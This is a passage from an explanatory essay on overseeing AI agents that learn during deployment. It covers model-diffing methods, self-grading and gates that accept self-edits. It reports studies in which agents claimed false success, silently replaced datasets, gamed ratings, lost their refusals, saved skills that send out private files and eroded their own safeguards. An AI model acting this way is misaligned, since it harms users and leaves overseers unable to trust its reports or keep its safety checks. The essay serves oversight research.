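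The shop should keep a set of chats with known answers and run the probe on them after every training round and every large change to the insight store. If the scores have only shifted, a new threshold is enough. If the two groups now overlap, the shop has to fit a new probe. Either repair requires recent chats in which staff have checked whether the claim was true.

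## When insights are stored in weights or vectors instead of text

Suppose the shop stops using its insight store and instead trains its model every month on chats that customers rated five stars. The new model picks up the habit that insight 112 described, but the manager can no longer find the habit with a text search, reword it or delete it. A probe would help only if the manager already knew what to look for.

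### Learning without writing an insight

In this kind of learning, the agent handles some tasks and the system keeps the trajectories with good outcomes. *Finetuning*, which means further training of an existing model, then adjusts the weights so that the model gives a higher probability to the text in those trajectories. The new version handles the next tasks and so produces the next batch of training data. With a text store, the store $M$ changed and the weights $\theta$ stayed fixed. Here it is the other way round:

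$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \Delta\theta_t \quad \text{while} \quad M_{t+1} = M_t$$

$\Delta\theta_t$ is the change from one round of training, which can consist of billions of small numbers.

Some systems also write their own training material. *Self-Adapting Language Models*, published by Zweiger, Pari and colleagues at MIT in June 2025, describes an early example called SEAL. The model read a passage and wrote a "self-edit", typically a list of statements that followed from the passage. The system finetuned the model on this list, then tested it on questions about the passage without showing it the text. If the finetuned version answered well, reinforcement learning made the model more likely to write similar self-edits. After two rounds, it answered 47.0 per cent of the questions correctly, up from 33.5 per cent when it trained on the passages alone. An overseer can read a self-edit,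 which is an advantage over training on raw chats. But the reward depended on the answers, so nothing in the training kept the self-edits clear or complete for a human reader.

Fewer products learn by changing weights than by storing text. Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues write in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* that memory features are already widely used, while changing weights after release is still a research topic. The essay *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* argues that learning in the weights may be closer than people think, and that some alignment research assumes weights stay frozen. The shop's monthly training is ordinary finetuning on a schedule, so it requires no breakthrough.

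A review before release soon goes out of date, as it does with a growing insight store. Oxford AIGI's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* gives the hypothetical example of a coding assistant whose weights change whenever users accept, reject or correct its suggestions. After six months, its users are working with a model that nobody has evaluated. Pacchiardi and colleagues want evaluators to follow how such a system changes over time (the "trajectories" in their title) instead of treating it as fixed.

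An agent can also keep its memory as vectors. Many text stores contain vectors too, but only as an index for finding the right insight, and the model still receives a sentence. In a true vector memory, the model receives the vectors themselves. Where the vectors for words would normally go, a program inserts vectors that training has found:

$$y = \pi_\theta\big([m_1, \ldots, m_k;\, e(x)]\big)$$

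$e(x)$ stands for the vectors of the words in the new task, and $m_1$ to $m_k$ are the memory. Training adjusts the numbers in $m_1$ to $m_k$ until the outputs score well, without changing the weights. These numbers can take any value, so a memory vector need not correspond to any word. The overseer could look up the nearest word, but the vector may affect the model quite differently from that word. An activation oracle or a natural language autoencoder might describe the vector, but the usual risk of invented details could be higher here because those tools learned from activations from ordinary text.

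### What an overseer loses and what survives

| Task for the overseer | Text store | Vector memory | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read what the agent learned | Open the store | Rely on another model's description | Compare two versions of the model |
| Find everything about refunds | Search the text | Search any labels or source runs saved with the vectors | Search the training data |
| Remove one insight | Delete the sentence | Delete the vector, if it holds only that insight | Go back to an earlier version and retrain without the data behind it |
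| Trace an insight to its evidence | Follow the source links, if the store has them | Follow the source links, if the store has them | Narrow it down to the training set, but not to particular chats |
| Test whether it drives behaviour | Rerun without the sentence | Rerun without the vector | Rerun with the earlier version or a retrained copy |

The right-hand column depends on the shop keeping the training data for each round and the *checkpoint*, a saved copy of the weights, from before it. A checkpoint of a model with 8 billion weights takes about 16 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so a year of monthly checkpoints would fit on a cheap disk. To be able to repeat a round, the shop also needs to save the training program, its settings and the order of the data.

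With these, the manager can run a version of the removal experiment. The shop goes back to February's checkpoint and trains a copy on March's chats, leaving out the ones where the agent paid without a photo. The copy and the real March model then handle the same test chats. If the copy asks for photos and the March model doesn't, the habit probably came from the omitted chats. Because training is partly random, the shop should train each version at least twice with different random seeds. This experiment needs new training runs for every suspected habit, whereas deleting a sentence from a text store takes seconds.

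Agents can ignore insights stored as text, and those that Zhao, Wang and colleagues tested often neglected the content of theirs. Finetuning changes the model directly, so there is no separate advice for it to ignore. A company may therefore get more dependable learning from finetuning, even though the result is harder to inspect than text.

The surviving training data is easier to read than the weights, but it can mislead. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder et al., 2025) examines a model from an earlier experiment on "subliminal learning". That model was trained on sequences of numbers generated by another model with a strong preference for cats, and it came to prefer cats too. A person who read every line of the data would have seen only numbers. This matters for an agent that trains on its own output, because all of its training data comes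 from a model that already has habits. Even if the shop removed every chat in which the agent skipped a photo, chats about delivery times might still pass on part of the habit. Nobody has shown this for refunds, but the possibility is a reason to examine the trained model as well as the data.

### Training a model to describe its own change

*Model diffing* compares two versions of a model to find out what changed. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) frame this as a question-answering task. A method receives the original model, a finetuned version and a plain-English question about the difference, and has to answer correctly. Researchers can create as many test cases as they like by choosing the answer first and training a model to fit it.

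Their own method, Diff Interpretation Tuning (DIT), relies on *low-rank adapters*. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that a program can attach to a model or remove again. It changes each table of weights $W$ to

$$W' = W + UV^{\top}$$

where $U$ and $V$ are tables with only $r$ columns, and $r$ is the rank. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers, an adapter of rank 1 needs 8,192 numbers instead of almost 17 million. DIT works in five steps:

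1. Choose a topic, such as basketball, and have a language model write chats by an assistant that keeps referring to it.
2. Finetune a copy of the original model on these chats.
3. Repeat this for thousands of topics, which gives thousands of finetuned copies with known answers.
4. Train a single further adapter that makes any of these copies name its own topic when asked.
5. Attach this adapter to a finetuned model that was not in the training set, and ask the same question.

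In step 4, training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(A) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{t}\ln P_{M_i \oplus A}\big(y_{i,t} \mid q_i,\, y_{i,<t}\big)$$

$M_i$ is the $i$-th finetuned copy, $A$ is the adapter, and $\oplus$ means attaching one to the other. $q_i$ is the question and $y_{i,t}$ is token $t$ of the correct answer. Training changes only $A$. The adapter cannot simply memorise topics, because it has to work with every copy and the question is always the same. Only the change in a copy's weights indicates the right answer.

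In the first test, Goel and colleagues hid each model's topic behind a trigger, which made it hard for an outsider to find. One model, for example, referred to the NBA only if the user's message began with a code starting with 432. The team trained the adapter on 4,660 such models and tested it on 100 others, and a language model graded the answers on a five-point scale. DIT scored 4.76. Asking the finetuned models directly, without the adapter, scored 1.21, and guessing the topic from their answers to 20 ordinary questions scored 1.38. Someone who already knew the trigger and asked 20 questions did about as well as DIT.

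The method also worked on triggers that were absent from its training. DIT scored 4.66 when the trigger was an invisible character at the start of the message and 4.58 when the character was at a random position. This is the most useful result for the shop, because a habit in the weights may appear only under conditions that nobody thinks to test. The adapter was trained only on rank-1 changes, but it also worked on larger adapters. On models with all their weights retrained, it did well with Gemma3-4B and noticeably worse with Qwen3-4B.

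In the second test, each model had learned to write short news stories expanding on one headline, such as one about a dragon boat race in Vancouver. The adapter trained on 8,760 of these models and then had to state the headlines of 100 others. It beat all three baselines, including a language model that summarised a story written by the finetuned model. However, the topic and headline adapters were each essentially useless at the other's task. Goel and colleagues think training on more varied changes could help.

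To use DIT, the shop would therefore have to build its own training set of thousands of small models, each with a different customer-service habit. One model might skip photos below £20, and another might offer a voucher before a refund. Nobody has tested whether an adapter can report conditional habits like these. Its output might instead describe the closest habit from the training set, in equally confident wording. The adapter is also trained for one original model, and after a year of monthly training, the shop's model could have changed too much for the adapter to work.

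### Comparing next-token scores

A cheaper method needs no adapter. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, compare the scores that two versions of a model give to each possible next token. These scores are called *logits*, and the model turns them into probabilities in its last step. For a token $v$ after a text $x$, the difference is

$$\Delta^{v}(x) = \ell^{v}_{\text{new}}(x) - \ell^{v}_{\text{old}}(x)$$

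The difference in log-probability is almost the same quantity:

$$\ln p_{\text{new}}(v \mid x) - \ln p_{\text{old}}(v \mid x) = \Delta^{v}(x) - c(x)$$

$c(x)$ comes from rescaling the probabilities to add up to 1. It is the same for every token in a given text, so both differences rank the tokens in the same order.

Suppose the text is "The weather today is" and the model has only three tokens to choose from. The logits here are invented:

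| Next token | Old logit | New logit | Difference in logits | Old probability | New probability | Difference in log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| sunny | 5.0 | 5.0 | 0.0 | 73.1% | 74.9% | +0.02 |
| cold | 4.0 | 3.9 | −0.1 | 26.9% | 24.9% | −0.08 |
| refund | −3.0 | −1.0 | +2.0 | 0.02% | 0.19% | +2.02 |

Both versions would nearly always continue with "sunny" or "cold", so a person reading their replies would see no change. But "refund" has risen far more than the other tokens, even though the text is about the weather. A single rise like this could be chance, so Diff Mining repeats the comparison at many positions in a large collection of ordinary web text, lists the tokens that rose most at each position, and counts how often each token is listed. The most frequent tokens form a fingerprint of the training.

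Kocher and colleagues tested whether the fingerprint helps an auditor by giving it to an AI agent running on GPT-5. The agent could question both versions of a model and had to work out what the finetuning was about. It did better with the fingerprint than without it. In another experiment, on models with planted biases, a single pass of Diff Mining found tokens related to roughly a third of the biases, without requiring a guess about what to look for. Auditing by hand is also difficult. In a contest that Kocher and colleagues mention, auditors had to tell two models that deliberately underperformed from three ordinary ones, and they classified only one of the five correctly.

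Diff Mining requires the scores for the whole vocabulary from both versions of the model, but not the weights or activations. A company that rents its model through a paid interface usually can't get those scores.

The refund habit is harder to detect because it is mainly something the agent no longer does. The method looks for tokens that became *more* likely, but a skipped check makes "photo" less likely. The shop could reverse the ranking to list the largest decreases. It would also need to replace the web text with its own chats about damaged goods, since a model has little reason to mention photos after a sentence about the weather. Kocher and colleagues found that, for models whose behaviour depended on the language of the query, switching to a multilingual collection revealed behaviours that the standard web text had not.

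### Comparing activations on unrelated text

The cat-loving model shows what a comparison of activations can add. Minder and colleagues ran the original and finetuned versions of each model on 10,000 samples of ordinary text and subtracted one set of activations from the other. They used the middle layer and only the first five tokens of each sample, and averaged the differences at each position $j$:

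$$\bar{\delta}_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\big(h^{\text{new}}_{j}(x_n) - h^{\text{old}}_{j}(x_n)\big)$$

Here $N$ is 10,000 and $h_j(x_n)$ is the activation at token $j$ of sample $n$. They interpreted $\bar{\delta}_j$ in two ways. First, they converted it into the words it most resembled, which for the cat-loving model included "cat", "kitty" and "tiger". Second, they added a multiple of it to the finetuned model's activations while the model wrote. With this addition, a model trained on risky financial advice answered a request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist by writing about tripling the risk to make higher returns.

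The test set contained 33 finetuned models, built from seven originals with between 1 and 32 billion weights. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, six had trained on harmful advice, six had learned to hide a secret word while giving hints about it, and the last was the cat-loving model. A GPT-5 agent with access to the activation results was more than twice as good at identifying the general purpose of the finetuning as agents that could only chat with the models. It was more than 30 times as good at identifying specific details, probably because the other agents hardly ever found any.

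Minder and colleagues think the trace is a form of overfitting. If every training example is about cake, the model learns to predict cake everywhere, including at the start of an unrelated web page. When they removed the average difference from a finetuned model's activations, the model did worse on its finetuning data and better on other text, which fits this explanation. Mixing unrelated text into the training data removed most of the trace. The method therefore detects narrow training well, but a model can learn something without leaving this kind of trace.

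*Crosscoders* look for differences in more detail. They extend the sparse autoencoder to two models by using the same features for both, with a separate direction for each:

$$h^{\text{old}} \approx b^{\text{old}} + \sum_j z_j\, d^{\text{old}}_j \qquad\quad h^{\text{new}} \approx b^{\text{new}} + \sum_j z_j\, d^{\text{new}}_j$$

The strength $z_j$ of feature $j$ on a given token is the same in both sums. If $d^{\text{old}}_j$ is close to zero and $d^{\text{new}}_j$ is not, the feature seems to exist only in the new version. For the shop, such a feature might respond to small claims without evidence.

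The word "seems" is necessary because training a crosscoder also rewards small directions, which can shrink $d^{\text{old}}_j$ to zero even when the old model already had a weak version of the concept. According to *paper highlights april 25*, a digest of AI safety papers, early crosscoders misidentified features as specific to chat-trained models. Improved versions largely avoid this but still explain only part of the difference in behaviour. Kocher and colleagues also say crosscoders are among the methods that need too much computing power for many uses. The evidence for crosscoders is harder to judge than a score on models with known changes, so the shop would do better to start with the comparisons that need less computing power.

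### From one narrow topic to many small updates

Most of the models in these tests had learned one thing in one round of training. The shop's model would be trained twelve times a year, each time on thousands of chats about refunds, late parcels, sizes and passwords. The comparison methods could do much worse in those conditions, and a few experiments give some idea of how much worse.

Kocher and colleagues varied the amount of unrelated text in the training data, from none to twice the amount of finetuning data. At every ratio, Diff Mining found more relevant tokens than activation differences did, and the agent that used its tokens scored higher. This is encouraging because unrelated text weakens activation differences. But the extra text was neutral, and the models still had only one subject to learn. In the shop's data, the model could learn something from every chat, and a harmful habit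 might come from one chat in fifty.

They also examined a model that had learned two subjects together, a false baking technique and false facts about comments in Python code. A statistical method called *non-negative matrix factorisation* sorted the boosted tokens into groups that tended to rise in the same places. Three of the five groups were baking words, coding words (with a stray "Cake") and fragments of words in capitals from the headings of the training documents. An auditor would learn from these groups that the model had studied baking and code, but not which false claims it had learned. The shop's manager would face the same problem, because a token list headed by "refund", "sorry" and "parcel" would only confirm that the model had trained on customer service.

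The shop can reduce this problem by comparing the March model with the copy retrained without the quick refunds, instead of with February's model. Both versions were trained on customer service, so the words they have in common mostly drop out, and what remains should come from the quick refunds. The shop can only use this method to check for a habit it already suspects.

Repeated training adds a difficulty of its own. After twelve rounds, the total change in the weights is the sum of all the monthly changes:

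$$\theta_{12} - \theta_0 = \Delta\theta_1 + \Delta\theta_2 + \cdots + \Delta\theta_{12}$$

Suppose training in March taught the agent to skip photos and training in September taught it to ask for them again. Comparing the first and last versions could show no change, although the shop overpaid for six months. Comparing each month's version with the previous one would reveal both changes if they were large. But if the score for "refund" rises by 0.2 every month, and a change has to reach 1 to stand out from the other tokens, monthly comparisons would miss the rise, while a comparison with the original model would detect it from the fifth month. The shop therefore needs both kinds of comparison and has to keep every checkpoint to make them.

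The SEAL experiments, which were designed to measure performance, included some sequential training. When Zweiger and colleagues applied self-edits for one passage after another, the model gradually got worse at questions about the earlier passages. Changing the weights to teach a model one thing can therefore damage something else it learned, whereas adding a sentence to a file leaves the existing text intact. This also makes a list of everything the model has trained on an unreliable guide to what it still knows. None of the diffing results above comes from a model that learned in successive rounds like this, so their success rates are best read as an upper range for the shop's case.

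### What the UK AI Security Institute expects

The 25 experts whom Taylor and colleagues interviewed for *Loss of Oversight* came from AI companies, government, non-profits and universities. The report treats memory as a subject in its own right, alongside four other sources of evidence for oversight. The five are:

- the model's behaviour
- its chain of thought
- its internal activations and circuits
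- its memory architecture
- training that makes a model more honest about itself

Across these, it identifies more than twenty ways oversight could get worse and rates them by likelihood and severity for the period before AI systems fully automate AI research.

According to the report, today's systems store memories and communicate with each other in text, which helps oversight. Future systems might store memories as vectors or keep changing their weights between sessions, and either could undermine oversight. This forecast is based on interviews, a literature review and the institute's own analysis. The diffing experiments partly support it, because recovering even a single topic from a change in weights took a lot of work.

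UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* explains four of the experts' disagreements. They disagreed on whether models that reason in hidden internal states will replace models that reason in text, and on whether watching and blocking an agent's actions is enough to prevent harm. They also disagreed on how much one can learn from *honeypots*, staged situations that tempt a model to misbehave, and on whether a model trained to be open with overseers will still be open in real use. None of these is about memory itself, but the last is relevant to DIT, which also trains a model to report on itself and then relies on that report for cases outside its training set. The adapter's failure to carry over from topics to headlines is a small piece of evidence for the experts who doubt that trained openness will last in real use.

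Another disagreement was about concepts that humans don't have. All the diffing methods described here report their results in human words, as an answer, a list of tokens or a feature label. If a model learned a useful pattern that no word describes, these methods might miss it or mislabel it as something familiar.

The report recommends that developers keep reasoning and memory in text where possible, and keep logs that allow them to reproduce worrying behaviour. It also recommends that they state which properties their safety claims rely on and keep measuring those properties, so that they notice if a claim stops being true. These recommendations are the institute's own, and the experts it interviewed don't necessarily endorse them. Taylor, giving his own view, would like more researchers to measure whether a model's internal concepts shift during training and whether this makes white-box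 methods harder to apply later.

The shop could keep its memory in text and still train the model. The system could write the insight as a sentence, as it did with insight 112, and use that sentence to select chats for the next round of training. The manager would then have a written record of what the training was meant to teach, and could test the new model for that habit. The record would not cover anything else the model learned from those chats, so the shop would still have to compare the old and new versions.

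## Checking the claimed improvements and reviewing each change

Comparing two versions of an agent can show what changed, but not whether the change was an improvement. That depends on outcomes, and in many systems a model judges those too. If the shop's agent counts every happy customer as a success, its reported success rate will rise as it pays more false claims.

### When an agent grades its own work

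Self-grading can go wrong without any intent to deceive. The grading model often shares the agent's assumptions, so if the agent has misread the refund policy, the grader will probably misread it too. A grader that sees only the agent's report also can't check whether the reported steps happened. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a research agent that claimed success on all eight of its tasks, although none of the results passed verification. The agent's claims matched the verified results only when the program around it enforced the checks.

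Share prices allow a more detailed comparison. In *Governed Self-Evolution for Autonomous Investing*, Feng, Lau and colleagues (2026) tested Steward, a system of nine AI agents that traded US shares in a practice account for five months. One agent graded recent trades every evening and rated 134 of 163 sales correct. But only 42 per cent of the holdings that the agents chose to sell did worse than the market over the next 20 trading days. A sale can be sensible when made and look bad later, so the grades weren't necessarily all wrong. Still, an overseer who saw only the grades would have had little reason to examine how Steward decides when to sell.

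Even an accurate score becomes inflated when a system uses it to choose among many updates. Suppose the shop's agent writes 20 insights that make no difference, and the system tests each one on a different set of 100 past claims. The agent decides 80 per cent of claims correctly, so the scores will typically vary by about four points either way by chance. The best of the 20 will score about 87 per cent on average. If the shop keeps that insight and reports its score, it will report a gain of about seven points, but the agent will still decide only about 80 per cent of later claims correctly.

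### Four pitfalls in AI scientist systems

AI scientist systems carry out machine-learning research from the idea to the finished paper, so they constantly choose among their own results. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested two open-source systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, for four pitfalls. They invented a task, deciding whether a string of coloured shapes obeys a hidden rule, so that the models couldn't have seen the answers in training.

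| Pitfall | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing unsuitable benchmarks | The system picked 4 of 20 datasets, knowing the best previous score on each but not its difficulty | Agent Laboratory took the first four on the list in 82.4% of runs that made a choice. The AI Scientist v2 made 47.1% of its choices from the easiest group, against 18.0% when it didn't know the scores |
| Data leakage (learning from the test data) | The researchers gave 20% or 30% of test items the wrong label, so an honest method could score only about 80% or 70% | Neither system looked at the test data, but both sometimes used part of the dataset or made up a new one. Three runs of The AI Scientist v2 reported 100% |
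| Misusing metrics | The system had two equally valid measures, and wrong labels made one look worse | Neither system favoured the flattering measure. Agent Laboratory's choice depended on which measure the prompt listed first |
| Selecting results after the fact | The system chose the best of five projects after the researchers had reversed their test scores | The AI Scientist v2 chose the project with the worst training results in 49% of trials, and never did so before the reversal. For Agent Laboratory, the figures were 10% and 1% |

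The made-up datasets are the most troubling result. When Agent Laboratory replaced or cut down the data, it didn't mention this in its papers, so a reader would have assumed the scores came from the original dataset. Luo and colleagues discovered the changes by reading the code and logs.

They then measured how much these records help an auditor. For each pitfall, they assembled 200 projects, half of which contained it. Data leakage and metric misuse were rare or absent, so they planted examples by editing the projects, for instance by adding the test data to the training set and changing the logs to match. The auditor was a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, with instructions on what to look for. Guessing would be 50 per cent accurate.

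| Pitfall | Accuracy with the paper alone | Accuracy with paper, logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Unsuitable benchmarks | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Data leakage | 45.5% | 80.0% |
| Misused metrics | 49.0% | 73.5% |
| Selection after the fact | 53.5% | 70.0% |
| All four | 51.4% | 74.0% |

With only the paper, the auditor did about as well as guessing. It did much better with the full record, but still wrongly flagged 30 per cent of the clean projects. If one project in ten had a pitfall, fewer than a quarter of its flags would be correct. Planted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones, but a newer model or a human auditor might do better.

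In the shop, the agent's monthly report on its own progress is the equivalent of the paper, so an auditor should also ask for the logs, the code and every abandoned version. Outsiders often can't get all of these. Ding and colleagues examined 24 AI research systems and found that 83 per cent had public code, but only 38 per cent had public random seeds or execution traces, which are needed to reproduce a run.

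### Safety lost through accumulated memory

An update can raise an agent's score on ordinary tasks while damaging something those tasks don't measure. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) uses the term *misevolution* for cases where an agent's self-improvement leads to unintended and harmful results. In one experiment, a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B spent three rounds on software repairs and distilled strategies from its own trajectories. The researchers then asked it for harmful code, with and without these strategies in the prompt. Without them, it refused 99.4 per cent of the requests and carried out 0.6 per cent. With them, it refused 54.4 per cent, carried out 20.6 per cent, and neither refused nor succeeded in the remaining quarter.

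Nobody had planted harmful advice in the strategies. However, the main comparison does not include dummy strategies, so some of the decline could come from having a long block of coding advice in the prompt, whatever the advice says. The exact cause would matter little to the shop, since an agent with a full insight store always has such a block in its prompt.

Shao and colleagues also found *reward hacking*, in which an agent repeats whatever earned good feedback even when this harms the user or the business. They wrote 40 short histories in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each showing which actions had scored well, and gave the agent a new request. In more than 60 per cent of cases, leading models of the time repeated the high-scoring actions against somebody's interests. In one case, a medical agent reassured a patient who had been shot and suggested deep breathing. Without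 the histories, no model did anything unsafe. Because the researchers wrote the histories by hand to elicit this behaviour, the rate is weak evidence of how often it happens in ordinary use.

Another test let the memory grow by itself. An agent built on Qwen2.5-72B served simulated customers for 100 rounds, and the researchers tested it on ten requests every ten rounds. Its safety was stable until it collapsed at round 60. The logs showed that between rounds 50 and 60 the agent had refunded an unreasonable request and received a high rating, after which it treated refunds as a way to earn ratings. This case closely resembles insight 112, except that a single chat was enough to start it.

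It was one run with few test requests, so the exact timing means little. But the size of the test also shows how easily a check can give false comfort. If an agent passes all $n$ test cases, then with 95 per cent confidence its true failure rate $f$ satisfies

$$f \le 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

For ten cases the exact limit is 26 per cent, so an agent with a perfect score could still be mishandling a quarter of such requests. To lower the limit to 1 per cent, the shop would need about 300 cases without a failure.

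Safety declined more gradually, over 200 training steps, when models trained on their own data. Regular checks therefore suit retraining better than a growing memory, where one unusual chat can suddenly change the agent. Telling the agent to treat its memories only as references helped somewhat. The coding agent's refusal rate recovered to 66.9 per cent, and unsafe choices in the reward-hacking cases fell from 71.8 to 51.4 per cent.

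### Later tests with 2026 agents

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) has added a similar comparison, with and without accumulated memory, to its risk assessment. In the most detailed follow-up, *Practice Makes Unsafe*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested four agent programs (Claude Code, Codex, Hermes and OpenClaw) with several methods of saving *skills*, reusable procedures that an agent writes after its tasks. In each sequence, the agent did nine malicious and nine related harmless tasks, then three harmless tasks in a new session that kept only the skills.

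Agents wrote unsafe skills in all 21 combinations of agent and method, and in 15 the harm carried over into a new session. In the paper's example, a user once asks for an automatic step that sends private settings files to an outside address, and the agent saves this as its standard procedure. Later, when someone asks only for the usual set-up, the agent sends the files again.

These results confirm that a learned procedure can persist beyond the request that created it. They don't replicate the spontaneous decline that Shao and colleagues found, because Mao and colleagues planted the malicious tasks. All four programs ran on the same model, MiniMax-M2.7, so the results may differ for other models. *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (2026) examines conditions closer to ordinary use. Its agents reused permissions that no longer applied, even though nobody had poisoned their memory and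 their prompts told them to respect authorisation.

Mao and colleagues also found that learning improved performance on harmless tasks in 15 combinations and increased harm on malicious tasks in 17. A company that chose its method by performance alone could easily pick one that made its agent more dangerous.

### When every update passes and the whole gets worse

Suppose the refund agent's instructions tell it to ask for a photo, check the courier's record, look at the customer's earlier claims and pass doubtful cases to staff. If the agent proposes to drop the photo, the other three safeguards still catch most false claims, so a test shows faster replies and no new harm, and the shop approves the change. The agent can then justify dropping the courier check in the same way, and so on until too few safeguards remain.

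So, Liu and Long (2026), in *Masked Erosion*, studied this process in agents that edit their own instructions. An *acceptance gate* decides whether to keep each edit, usually by testing the old and new versions on a batch of tasks. They measured what such a gate can't see as the *margin*, the smallest number of further safeguards whose loss would leave the agent unprotected:

$$m(T) = \min\{\,|T \setminus T'| : T' \subseteq T,\ h(T') > 0.05\,\}$$

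Here $T$ is the set of safeguards still in place, $T'$ is any smaller set of them that could remain, and $h(T')$ is the rate of harm with only the safeguards in $T'$. $|T \setminus T'|$ is the number of safeguards that would have to be removed to get from $T$ to $T'$. If the refund agent becomes unsafe only after losing three of its four safeguards, its margin is 3. Removing the photo safeguard reduces the margin to 2 without changing the harm rate.

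In one set of tests, the agent's notes contained another person's working password, and using it counted as harm. The researchers repeatedly proposed deleting a safeguard and used a gate to accept or reject each deletion. A simple gate that kept any version solving more tasks accepted 48 per cent of the deletions, mostly because of random variation in the scores. After eight rounds, five of six agents had lost their protection, and four of those had no safeguards left. There was no warning in the test batches, because deletions that still left the agent protected caused no new harm in any of the 114 relevant tasks.

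A gate that demanded a statistically significant gain accepted only 4 per cent, and all of its agents stayed protected. However, this works only if the safeguards cost nothing. The strength of the evidence for a gain grows with

$$z = \frac{g\sqrt{n}}{\sigma}$$

where $g$ is the average gain in task success, $n$ is the number of tasks in the batch and $\sigma$ measures how much results vary. When a safeguard really does slow the agent down, deleting it brings a real gain, and a larger batch makes that gain easier to confirm. In a second environment, where one safeguard reduced task success by 15 points, gates with 20-task batches kept all six agents protected, while gates with 40-task batches lost all six. More testing made matters worse because the tests mostly measured the wrong thing.

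The lost margin matters when something other than the insights changes, such as the model. One agent misused credentials in 2.5 per cent of runs with its original model, but in 57.5 per cent after the researchers switched it to a weaker one. A company that moves its agent to a cheaper model should therefore repeat its safety tests, even if the insights are the same.

Most of the 411 experiments tested deletions that the researchers proposed, so they don't show how often agents would drop safeguards by themselves. In the 18 where a language model rewrote the text freely, it rarely removed a safeguard outright but often relaxed the check inside it. An insight can have the same effect. Insight 112 deletes nothing from the shop's instructions, but an agent that follows it would skip one of the checks.

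So and colleagues found two remedies that preserve the margin. One is to freeze the safety text so that no update can change it. The other is to test the agent with each remaining safeguard removed in turn before accepting an update, and to reject the update if removing any one of them leaves the agent unsafe.

### Governed self-evolution in a trading system

Steward combines a frozen part with a gate for everything else. Feng and colleagues start from four failures that can happen in a self-improving system without anyone observing them:

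- *Self-grading*: the system learns from its own optimistic assessment instead of the outcome.
- *Discipline erosion*: an update weakens the rules that limit risk.
- *Unauditable change*: no record connects an update to its evidence, so nobody can find or reverse a bad one.
- *Undetected inertness*: an update passes every check but changes no decision, and the system reports progress it hasn't made.

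They call a system *governed* if it meets five requirements:

| Requirement | What it means | Failure it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Typed record | The system stores every decision in a fixed format with its exact input | Self-grading, unauditable change |
| Outcome grading | Ordinary code computes every learning signal from real outcomes | Self-grading, unauditable change |
| Typed proposals | Every proposed update has a fixed format and cites the graded record | Discipline erosion, unauditable change |
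| Gated application | Code accepts or rejects each proposal, logs the reason, can undo it in one step and can't reach a fixed core | Discipline erosion, unauditable change |
| Verification | The system reruns recorded inputs with and without the update | Undetected inertness |

The fixed core contains the arithmetic that turns decisions into orders, the instructions of two agents that enforce discipline, and the risk limits, such as the rule that no holding may exceed 20 per cent of the account. Every proposal has a field for the agent whose instructions it would change, and the field accepts only six names, which do not include the two disciplinary agents. A proposal to relax their rules therefore fails before anybody has to judge it. This is stronger than telling a model not to touch its safety rules, because the model could ignore or reinterpret such an instruction.

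Each quarter, a language model reviews 90 days of results and may propose up to three insights. To pass a gate, each insight must be 20 to 300 characters long and cite a number from the record as justification. The gate also rejects near-duplicates and any text containing words such as "always", "never" or "override". Accepted insights go into a marked section of the agent's instructions, separate from the text that people wrote.

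These checks test an insight's form, not its content. Insight 112 would pass because it is short, contains none of the forbidden words and could easily cite an average rating. The gate would reject the manager's opposite version, "For orders under £20, always ask for a photo before refunding", because it contains the word "always". The shop would protect itself through the core, by writing the photo requirement into the payment software.

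### What the trading trial showed

Steward traded from 8 April to 10 September 2026 without a human deciding any trade. It gained 5.0 per cent, compared with 12.4 per cent for the US stock market, though with smaller daily swings. During a 24.6 per cent fall in semiconductor shares, it lost only 0.3 per cent, mostly because the agents had sold those shares in May. When tested alone on historical prices with random purchases, the core typically reduced the largest loss from 37 to 28 per cent. None of this shows that Steward improved itself, because the only insight it applied came on 30 September, after the trading record had ended.

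Its first proposal, in June, advised smaller purchases when there was bad economic news. The gate rejected it for being 282 characters long when the limit was 200. Reruns then showed that the advice would have changed purchases by no more than the usual variation between identical runs. The rejection did no harm, but that was luck, since the proposal was rejected only for its length.

The September insight was an instruction for the evening agent to give an explicit recommendation whenever it had recorded the same missed opportunity on three or more evenings. With the insight, the agent did so in 5 of 20 reruns where this applied, compared with none without it. But it named no more of the missed opportunities than before (25 of 64, compared with 26), because its input didn't include the count it needed. The reruns cost about $16 and revealed a fault that the gate could not detect.

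This is encouraging evidence that a company can trace and test an update with few resources, but it rests on only two proposals. The agent and grader are also less separate than the requirements suggest. Code calculates profits and hit rates, but the evening agent labels whether each trade was a mistake and why, and the quarterly review uses these labels. That agent is one of the six whose instructions the system is allowed to change, and the September insight changed them. A future insight could therefore alter how the system classifies its own mistakes.

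### Accepting, testing and undoing an update

The shop needs a *version history*, a dated copy of the agent's complete state after every update, including its instructions, code and insight store. With each version it should save the results of a *held-out test*, a set of cases the agent has never learned from. For the refund agent, these should include false claims that staff have investigated, because an agent that skips checks would score well if every customer in the test were honest. The shop must keep the results out of the agent's memory and regularly add new cases. Otherwise, it will gradually select updates that happen to suit the old ones.

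As with monthly retraining, the shop should compare each new version with a fixed reference version as well as the one before it. Otherwise, thirty updates could each pass while lowering the detection rate for false claims by one percentage point, taking it from 90 to 60 per cent.

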